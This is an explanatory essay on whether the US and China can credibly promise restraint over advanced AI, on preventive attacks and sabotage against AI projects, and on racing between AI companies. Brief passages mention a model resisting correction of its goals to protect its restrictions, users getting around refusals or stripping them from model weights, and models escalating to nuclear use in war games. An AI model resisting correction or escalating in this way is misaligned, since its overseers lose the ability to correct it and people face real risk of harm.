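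Some demonstrations avoid the problem. If a model proves an unsolved mathematical theorem, anyone with the training can check the proof without seeing the model, though the proof is little evidence of how useful the model would be in war. A government could give better evidence by telling its rival about a hundred serious flaws its AI had found in the rival's own software, which a country with weak AI could not easily do. The rival could then repair those flaws, but it still would not know about any the government had kept back.

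## Whether states can make promises of restraint credible

Even if a government knew how strong its rival's AI was, it would still have to guess what the rival would do with it. The leading state could promise to leave others alone, but this would reassure them only if they believed it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They define restraint narrowly, so the United States could still build the most powerful AI in the world but would not use it to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could.

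They recommend this for America's own sake, because a preventive war with China would be very damaging to the United States even if it won. There is also a precedent from the Cold War, when Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with Moscow stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Two reasons to doubt the promise

A promise made today has to bind a much stronger state later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is Powell's commitment problem from the rising state's side. If America behaves well while other countries can still hurt it, that is weak evidence that it will behave well once they can't. Penalties may also lose their force, because a fine that would be painful now might be trivial if AI made the American economy many times larger.

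A state that promises restraint may change its intentions when its leaders or its strength change, which is called the type shift problem. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so rivals can't judge from past behaviour how officials would use it, and may assume the worst.

An example that follows their model shows how small a doubt could lead to war. Suppose China would lose 10 in a preventive war that stopped the American project, and 100 if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it against China. China should attack if it puts the chance of American domination above 10%. A 15% chance that a later American government will not be peaceful is enough, even if China is certain that the present one is. If China would lose 50 in the war, it should tolerate any chance up to 50%.

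### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an act that shows intentions because a state with other intentions would not be willing to pay for it. Patell and Guest also use the term for acts that change what a state will want to do later. They take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| | **The state pays whatever it does later** | **The cost depends on whether it keeps its promise** |
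|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk costs, such as spending on research into making AI models respect other countries' sovereignty | Reducible costs, such as AI chips that it places abroad and would lose if it attacked |
| **It pays later** | Instalment costs, such as a commitment to fund that research every year | Tying hands, such as a public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |

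Sunk costs can make a threat believable, because a government that does not intend to fight has less reason to pay for mobilising an army, for example. Sunk costs are much less useful for reassurance. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war with China, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 from domination while a peaceful one would gain nothing. The peaceful government would spend up to 10 to prevent the war, but the aggressive one would spend up to 60, because peace would also preserve its chance to dominate. The spending therefore doesn't show China which kind of government it faces, since the aggressive one would match any amount the peaceful one would spend.

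Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Research spending is also a weak signal because AI developers want models that follow instructions anyway, so China could not easily tell how much they would have spent without the promise.

Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. In the example, a penalty of 50 or more would remove the aggressive government's reason to dominate. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so China could trust the promise without knowing which kind it faced.

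In one special case, the promise would also reveal intentions. An aggressive government might fear that if it left its advantage unused, China would catch up and become dangerous. If it expected to lose more than 10 this way, and the penalty for breaking the promise was above 60, it would rather fight at once than make the promise, and its refusal would show that it was aggressive.

But it is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country gained from it. Foreign penalties would matter little to a dominant state. Patell and Guest think the prospect of ruling as a tyrant would deter some American leaders, but probably not enough of them to make the promise credible by itself.

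Reducible costs avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could leave a deposit with a third party and get it back only if it kept its promise. If the deposit were money, the United States could wait until it was returned and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

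The deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and no one knows how to calculate how much that is. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and China at the same time. The United States takes a risk too, because in the model it loses the deposit if China attacks anyway.

An automatic punishment would need no third party. For example, a switch could cut the power to American military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if one party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The switch would be much more dangerous, because an enemy could try to disable part of the American military by faking evidence of an American strike.

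### Removing the option

The most reliable promise is one that a state has made itself unable to break. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that could not design overwhelming weapons, or that would refuse to design them no matter who asked. If China were sure the guarantee would hold, a change of US president would not matter.

Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that a model will refuse to design weapons. Users regularly find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the model's files can cheaply remove the refusals altogether. To trust such a guarantee, China would also have to know that nobody had altered the models since it last checked, and that no secret model existed elsewhere. Even a model that refused to design weapons might help to invent an ordinary technology that the army could use as a weapon.

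A restricted model might also help build an unrestricted successor. Developers could try to make each model refuse, but a model that protected its own restrictions might resist when they tried to correct a mistake in its goals. A guarantee strong enough to reassure China could therefore make the United States more likely to lose control of its AI.

The guarantee could instead apply to weapons. In 1986 Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use for attack. A modern version might fire only after an enemy had struck. But it would have to distinguish real attacks from any its owner might fake, and detect any the enemy might try to hide. Patell and Guest note that a limit based on location would be simpler. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace.

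However, a nuclear missile that could not enter China's airspace would also be useless for retaliation. If the limit lifted after a Chinese attack, the missile would again have to detect that an attack had happened. Active shields would also have to make up much of the American arsenal, or China would still fear the other weapons.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest accept that deposits and active shields are far outside present policy, and doubt that the United States would now give up so much control. Their more practical measures start with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United Nations Charter already commits the United States to respecting other countries' sovereignty, and developers could write the same principle into their specifications. The government could also adopt public rules for changing the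 specifications, and appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.

These measures would cover the government more than the companies that build the models. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what it needs. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that these companies have closer ties to the US government than they do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the achievement as a sign of American state power.

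Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law's wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a strike by AI-designed weapons, which could be shorter and involve no service members. The president must normally tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert action, but can delay doing so or tell only a few senior members. If Congress closed these gaps, a president would find it harder to use a decisive advantage in secret.

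Patell and Guest think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be. That depends largely on whether one measure would still work if another failed. A president determined to dominate could replace the officials, change the rules and ignore Congress, so a single decision might defeat all the measures. They would be more useful against a president who was undecided or whose government was divided. A public change to the rules would also warn China, but the warning would help only if China could still act on it.

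Too much reassurance can also be dangerous. If the United States showed that it could bind itself, rivals might threaten war to get other commitments that had nothing to do with their survival. Patell and Guest leave open how to keep such demands reasonable.

### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

China may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will be the country to get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate, because American promises need only keep the overall danger low enough that China does not attack.

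In the example, China attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it keeps the peace only if it is at least 90% sure that the United States will not misuse that advantage. If China instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States will get it if so, it puts the overall chance of an American advantage at 30%. It then keeps the peace as long as it puts the chance of misuse below one in three. Measures that lowered China's estimate of the chance of misuse from 50% to 30% would prevent war in the second case but not in the first.

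China would also be less afraid of an advantage it expected to be temporary, because the promise of restraint would have to last only until China caught up or found another source of strength.

But measures meant to reassure a rival can also remove the doubts about a decisive advantage that were keeping the peace. A new law on AI-designed weapons might lead China to think that the United States expected to have them soon. If China then thought an American advantage was 60% likely instead of 30%, it would tolerate only a one in six chance of misuse, so a suspected chance of 30% would again be enough for war. Rapid progress in AI could have the same effect without any new law. The best time to adopt such measures is therefore probably while a decisive advantage still seems remote, although governments then have the least reason to do so.

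### Promises not to attack

Mazarr also wants both countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States could make this official doctrine. Under his proposal, it would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others, and would work with China on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. China would have the strongest reason to break a promise not to attack when American domination seemed close, which is also when the promise would matter most. Mazarr would therefore combine these promises with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. In addition to protecting data centres, the United States would strengthen its power grid and other essential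 services, train people to cope with attacks, and practise running those services with parts of them not working. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so that neither the United States nor China faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, neither country would be much tempted to break its promises of restraint. If AI does produce a sudden lead, American resilience would help the United States survive an attack, but China still would not know what the United States meant to do with that lead.

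Frelinger and Mueller rely even less on trust. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Instead of trying to win the race or slow it, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. It could do both without believing anything China said. China might still find the countermeasures threatening because, as Jervis argued about missile defence, a system that protects one country can make another's deterrent useless.

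Resilience could also make American promises easier for China to believe if China were resilient too. If Chinese preparations halved the harm of American domination, China could tolerate a 20% chance of domination instead of 10%. American leaders who fear a preventive attack by China therefore have some reason to welcome these preparations.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The diplomatic record can be judged in the same way, by asking whether a government that planned to dominate would have said or done the same thing. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government with aggressive plans would also want this, to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. The statement is therefore weak evidence of either country's aims. It may still be useful, since neither country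 gains by misleading the other about a danger that both want to avoid.

The agreements of September 2026 also required little of either government. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the new dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

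That same weekend, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". He added that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Leading companies keep secrets for the same reason. But China could not check a foreclosure guarantee if the United States refused to show it anything.

Patell and Guest think that officials who keep stating the same aims can gradually change a rival's beliefs, even though insincere statements are easy to make. American officials have not been consistent. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according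 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

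Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The basic idea has also survived a change of American president, which is mildly encouraging, though a new government can easily keep a promise that requires it to give up little.

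The agreement limits what machines may decide but leaves people free to attack, so a president could personally order a strike with AI-designed weapons without breaking it. China would also struggle to tell whether an American officer had made a decision or had spent two seconds approving a computer's recommendation.

The chip restrictions cost more than any of these statements, because American companies lose sales. But they show that Washington is determined to stay ahead, which would be true whether it feared China or wanted to dominate it. The H200 sales are closer to a costly signal of restraint, since they help a rival catch up. The signal is weak, though, because Nvidia profits from the sales and keeps better chips for other customers. AsiaOne also reports Bessent's remark that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips.

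Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Each government would learn less about the other from another joint statement than from the first serious use of the incident channel. A country that reported a dangerous failure in its own AI before the other had noticed would be admitting a weakness to its main competitor, so a government that wanted only to look cooperative would probably keep quiet. Even so, the report would be evidence only of honesty about accidents, and a country that planned to dominate could still report accidents honestly.

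## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

A government that does not believe its rival's promises still has to decide whether an attack would make it safer. States have often watched a rival grow stronger and done nothing, because the danger seemed uncertain or war seemed worse. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI would change that. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms. If it did come, they think a state protecting its AGI monopoly would be more likely to start it than a state trying to prevent a rival from gaining one.

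### What the decision depends on

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, uses four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, quotes these variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

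The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these will come quickly and the first country to develop AGI will keep its lead. Slow adoption of AI would reduce the danger. An attack is more likely to work if AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, so the study, like Mazarr, recommends dispersing and protecting them. The main drawback of attacking is the risk of a general war. Leaders have less to lose by fighting early if they think such a war is coming anyway, or that a stronger rival will make intolerable demands.

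Much of this depends on what leaders believe. Clark thinks this puts people who advise governments about AI in an awkward position. Explaining how powerful AI might become could help officials prepare, but it could also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

A state that alone has AGI might be more dangerous than a state without it. Suppose a state without AGI sees a 30% chance that its rival's project will succeed and prove decisive, in which case the state would lose 100. Attacking would mean a loss of 20 and have a 50% chance of stopping the project. On average, the attack would prevent a loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the state waits. The rival then builds AGI and learns that it works. Suppose others are now sure to catch up unless the rival stops them, and it would lose 50 if they did. With its new weapons, the rival could attack at a loss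 of 10 and have a 90% chance of stopping them. On average, this would prevent a loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the rival attacks.

The result depends on the monopolist having a reliable way to attack without heavy losses. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, but it had few bombs at first and could not count on a quick victory over the Soviet army. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would not bring easy victories either, because enemies adapt and war between great powers is hard to win decisively. To the extent that policymakers share this view, the paper considers preventive and preemptive conflict over AGI unlikely.

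### From quiet sabotage to war

Most ways of attacking an AI project fall well short of war. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves. An attacker could also target people, from researchers to investors. It could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination, threats or propaganda, and states have used or considered nearly all of these against nuclear weapons programmes.

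Mueller sorts attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. Some examples show the range:

| | **Hard to attribute** | **Easy to attribute** |
|---|---|---|
| **Less extreme** | Secretly corrupting a training run | Openly threatening a company's investors |
| **More extreme** | Killing a researcher in what looks like an accident | Firing missiles at a data centre |

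Attacks are difficult to deter when the attacker has little to lose. Suppose that an attacker values stopping a rival's project at 100, and would lose 1 by attempting sabotage or 50 by fighting a war. War is worth fighting only if it has more than a 50% chance of stopping the project, while sabotage is worth trying if it has more than a 1% chance. If the victim also has a 20% chance of identifying the saboteur and inflicting a loss of 30 in return, the threshold for sabotage rises to 7%. To deter the attempt by defence alone, the victim would then have to defeat at least 93% of such attacks. Mueller argues more generally that even good defences may not discourage an attacker who risks almost nothing by trying.

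Threats of retaliation work better against missile attacks than against secret attacks, because the victim has to know whom to punish. Defences have to be paid for in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they leave uncovered. Mueller also considers rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology, and attacking the would-be attacker's forces first, though this could start the war it was meant to prevent.

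China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, copy as much as possible, and expect to put the technology to better use. China would then gain more from spying on American laboratories than from destroying them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

An earlier paper by Mueller, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons to consider how leaders would choose. It finds that uncertainty about AGI could either encourage or discourage an attack. Leaders who can imagine almost any danger may feel great pressure to act, but they may also hesitate to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing nobody can predict.

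### What states did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because a successful one can shift power suddenly and rivals can anticipate the shift. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It finds that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

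On that evidence, an American attack on a Chinese AI project is easier to imagine than the reverse, because only China is highly autocratic. The two countries' interests diverge, but their armies have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953.

Many of the actual attacks on rivals' nuclear programs came during wars that had already begun, so the attacker did not have to risk starting one. The Allies attacked the heavy water plant in Norway that supplied German scientists, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Mueller points out that a war over Taiwan could lead the United States or China to attack the other's AI industry even if AI played no part in causing the war.

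In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tested the more general claim that shifting power leads to war. They used estimates of expected changes in power, because leaders act on the future they expect, and found that war was more likely when the expected shift was large. This supports Powell's theory, but war is rare, so its probability can still be low when a large shift is expected.

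Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* why many arms programmes do not lead to war. As in Powell's model, a small shift in power is not worth a war. If the shift would be large and rivals can see the programme, the state running it can expect an attack, so it has good reason not to begin. War becomes a danger when the shift would be large and a state could hide its work until it was too late to stop. Its rival may then attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that was not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

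AI fits the dangerous case rather well, because other states can see data centres but not what happens inside them. If Washington came to believe that preventive attacks worked, it might attack China to stop a superintelligence project that did not exist.

#### China, 1960–1964

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes how the United States considered stopping China from acquiring nuclear weapons. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a nuclear China, and his officials studied air strikes, sabotage and joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or tolerate American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

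The following year, a State Department study concluded that China's arsenal would be too small to change the balance much, and that bombing would probably only delay China's nuclear program. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later.

Kennedy and Johnson faced much the same Chinese nuclear programme, but Kennedy expected it to have far greater consequences than Johnson did. The United States decided not to attack because it judged that it could live with a nuclear China, and it had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to eliminate its nuclear deterrent could not count on such a lead to protect it.

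#### Iraq, 1981

Israel suffered about as little military harm as a preventive attacker can when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. It sent eight F-16s to bomb the reactor, every aircraft returned, and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

The raid's long-term effects were much less favourable to Israel. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that it set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Israel had destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit and given Saddam Hussein a reason to try again out of their sight. An attack on a data centre could similarly turn a commercial project into a secret military one.

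#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing several leading nuclear scientists. Nine days later, American bombers dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed.

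The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Within a year, the United States was fighting a far larger war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), and used AI to sort intelligence and help choose targets. The second war had aims well beyond the nuclear programme, so it does not prove that the first attacks failed. But a government considering one limited strike on a rival's AI should consider that it may have to strike again.

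### What is different about AI in a nuclear-armed country

Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear facilities were attacked. Because the United States and China both have them, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think leaders would be most likely to do so if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

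Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian long-range bombers at their bases. Neither Israel nor Russia used nuclear weapons in reply. But both attackers were already at war, and Ukraine was fighting an invasion, so they had much less to lose than China or the United States would in peacetime.

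An AI project would also be harder to portray as illegitimate than Iran's nuclear programme was. Iran had signed a treaty promising not to build nuclear weapons, and the day before Israel attacked, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. No comparable treaty forbids building superintelligence. The target would probably belong to a company, and its data centre might also serve hospitals, banks and customers in neutral countries. If China killed an American company's engineers, the anger in the United States could outweigh the benefit to China of stopping their work.

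Another reason to expect more sabotage than war is that AI companies are easy to sabotage quietly. Unlike nuclear laboratories, they hire from around the world, rent computers from one another and connect their systems to the internet. An outage might also have an innocent cause, so the victim might take weeks to realise it had been attacked.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Damaging these sites, which rented out computing to businesses across the region, could put pressure on America's Gulf partners but could do little to slow the training of frontier models elsewhere. The strikes are good evidence that an army will target data centres once a war has begun, but almost none that a government would start a war to destroy one.

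### What games can show

No state is known to have gone to war to stop a rival's AI, so researchers have used games to study the question. In one, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players usually form four teams that represent governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to keep the front-runner from deploying it. The game's developers, who drew on 43 games over four years, also found that companies tended to talk to governments about safety but often gave it low priority themselves.

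In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior advisers to the American president. One scenario, which RAND ran four times, began with a cyberattack that was difficult to trace. Such exercises can show which questions officials ask first and what they wish they had prepared. They may also reveal an option nobody had thought of, or show that a plan depends on information the government will not have.

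Four peaceful runs of an exercise cannot show how likely war is. If each run had a 50% chance of ending in war, all four would still end peacefully about once in 16 attempts. Even with a thousand runs, the results would depend mostly on how the designers wrote the scenario and whom they invited. The people playing Chinese leaders are often Americans, who may give them the motives that Americans expect. Players also know that nobody will die if they attack. The exercises that Abecassis reported, in which sabotage was common, have the same problems, though they are useful evidence that players saw sabotage as an obvious move.

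Mathematical games, such as those by Root, are easier to check than exercises with former officials, because anyone who doubts the payoffs can change them and see how the result changes. But the result is reliable only if the payoffs are realistic.

Some researchers have had language models play the leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, gave five models control of simulated countries, with eight countries in each game. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, urge readers to look past the alarming headlines about more recent experiments. A model's behaviour in such a game depends on its instructions and reveals little about what a president would do, though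 it matters more if presidents begin asking models for advice.

### Striking first in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders worry more about an attack within the hour than about how strong a rival will be in a few years. AI could make the fear of an immediate attack worse even if no country was close to superintelligence and neither side had planned to fight.

Rendall and colleagues expect competition to speed up the automation of weapons and leave people less time to decide. A weaker state that was losing ground might want a machine to order nuclear retaliation, even though other governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. An enemy might then trick the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that automation could remove "human firebreaks", the points where a person must approve the next step and can refuse.

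A calculation shows why those points matter. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9%. A commander with time to look for other evidence should do so. A system programmed to fire at every alarm would be responding to a false one about 91% of the time.

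In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with so few, and correctly reported a false alarm. A well-designed machine might reason the same way, but someone would have to anticipate the situation. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed everyone behaved rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

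AI could also make leaders overconfident. If one side had secretly broken into the other's military systems, the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was, and both might expect to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information, but the two sides would have much less time to solve it.

A state would feel the most pressure to strike first if it feared losing its nuclear deterrent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to attack first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. The attack would be preventive if the state expected this to take a year. If it thought the rival was using AI to find its missile trucks that night, it might launch its missiles while it still could.

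Sabotage meant to prevent a shift in power could set off this kind of preemptive attack. Suppose China cut the electricity to American data centres to interrupt a training run, and a nearby air base or warning radar lost power too. American officers would not know why part of their defences had failed, and might reasonably suspect that a nuclear attack was coming, even though China wanted only to delay the training run. The same could happen if the United States sabotaged Chinese data centres, and China's smaller nuclear arsenal would be easier to destroy in a first strike.

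It is uncertain how often AI would cause such pressures. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that people had made many claims about AI and accidental escalation without testing them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect may change as armed forces gain experience with it. Better analysis could also help a frightened government recognise a false alarm. Without settling these questions, governments can reduce the danger from sabotage by keeping military warning and communications systems off the power lines and networks that serve commercial data centres.

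## Whether AI companies behave like rival states

Theories of war are about states, but private companies do most of the racing in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear one another's progress, keep secrets and doubt one another's promises, much as rival governments do. But they operate under governments, which can enforce their contracts, punish sabotage and make them follow the same rules. Fearon's gunslingers could not trust each other because they had no sheriff. American AI companies do have a government over them, so if they still can't slow down together, anarchy cannot be the whole explanation.

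### A company founded out of fear

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Musk later sued the company, and the case made their emails public. In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what might happen if it won.

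The founders soon feared the same thing from one another. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could make him a dictator if the company built AGI. Musk said he did not want such control, but they worried he would keep it anyway once AGI was close. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that by then the company would matter much more than any one person. This is Powell's commitment problem inside a single company, because they would lose the power to hold Musk to his word when they needed it.

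Attempts to make AI safer also added competitors. OpenAI was supposed to be a safer alternative to Google, but its success with ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to move faster. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and it became another leading competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

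### What a company can lose

Coming second usually hurts a company much less than conquest hurts a state. The company's customers can buy from several developers, its investors can own shares in its rivals, and its engineers can find other jobs. A company that falls behind may also recover. Google seemed to be behind after ChatGPT appeared, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google released a model that it said ranked first on an index of coding ability. In the game where racing endangers everyone, a milder penalty for coming second makes restraint easier, so restraint should be easier for companies than for states.

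However, a company also bears less of the damage from a disaster than a state does. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This incentive works best when the product endangers the customer. Suppose that hurrying adds a 5% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, mostly to other people. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion. Their expected loss is therefore only $50 billion, and they gain from hurrying if it is worth more than that to them. Lawsuits can't close this gap because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

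A government can close it by imposing rules before anything goes wrong, and the American government has shown that it can stop a release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody has that power over the United States or China. But Fortune also found that the administration was restricting models with few rules and little transparency, so a company that wants to slow down can't count on the government to restrain its rivals too.

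### The law on agreeing to slow down

States can sign a treaty that limits their weapons, but nobody can make them obey it. American courts could enforce an agreement between AI companies, but they might find an agreement to slow AI development illegal.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause in AI development might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the reason for them. These include agreements to produce less, and a joint pause might look like one.

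Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that stops may find that no others follow. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Features such as inspections and penalties would let companies trust the scheme, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

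Safety may not be a good defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the engineers said that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more generously. But a company that guessed wrong could spend years in court and owe three times the damage it had caused.

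Antitrust officials are less worried. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows enough cooperation on safety, and that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run it, said such work needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

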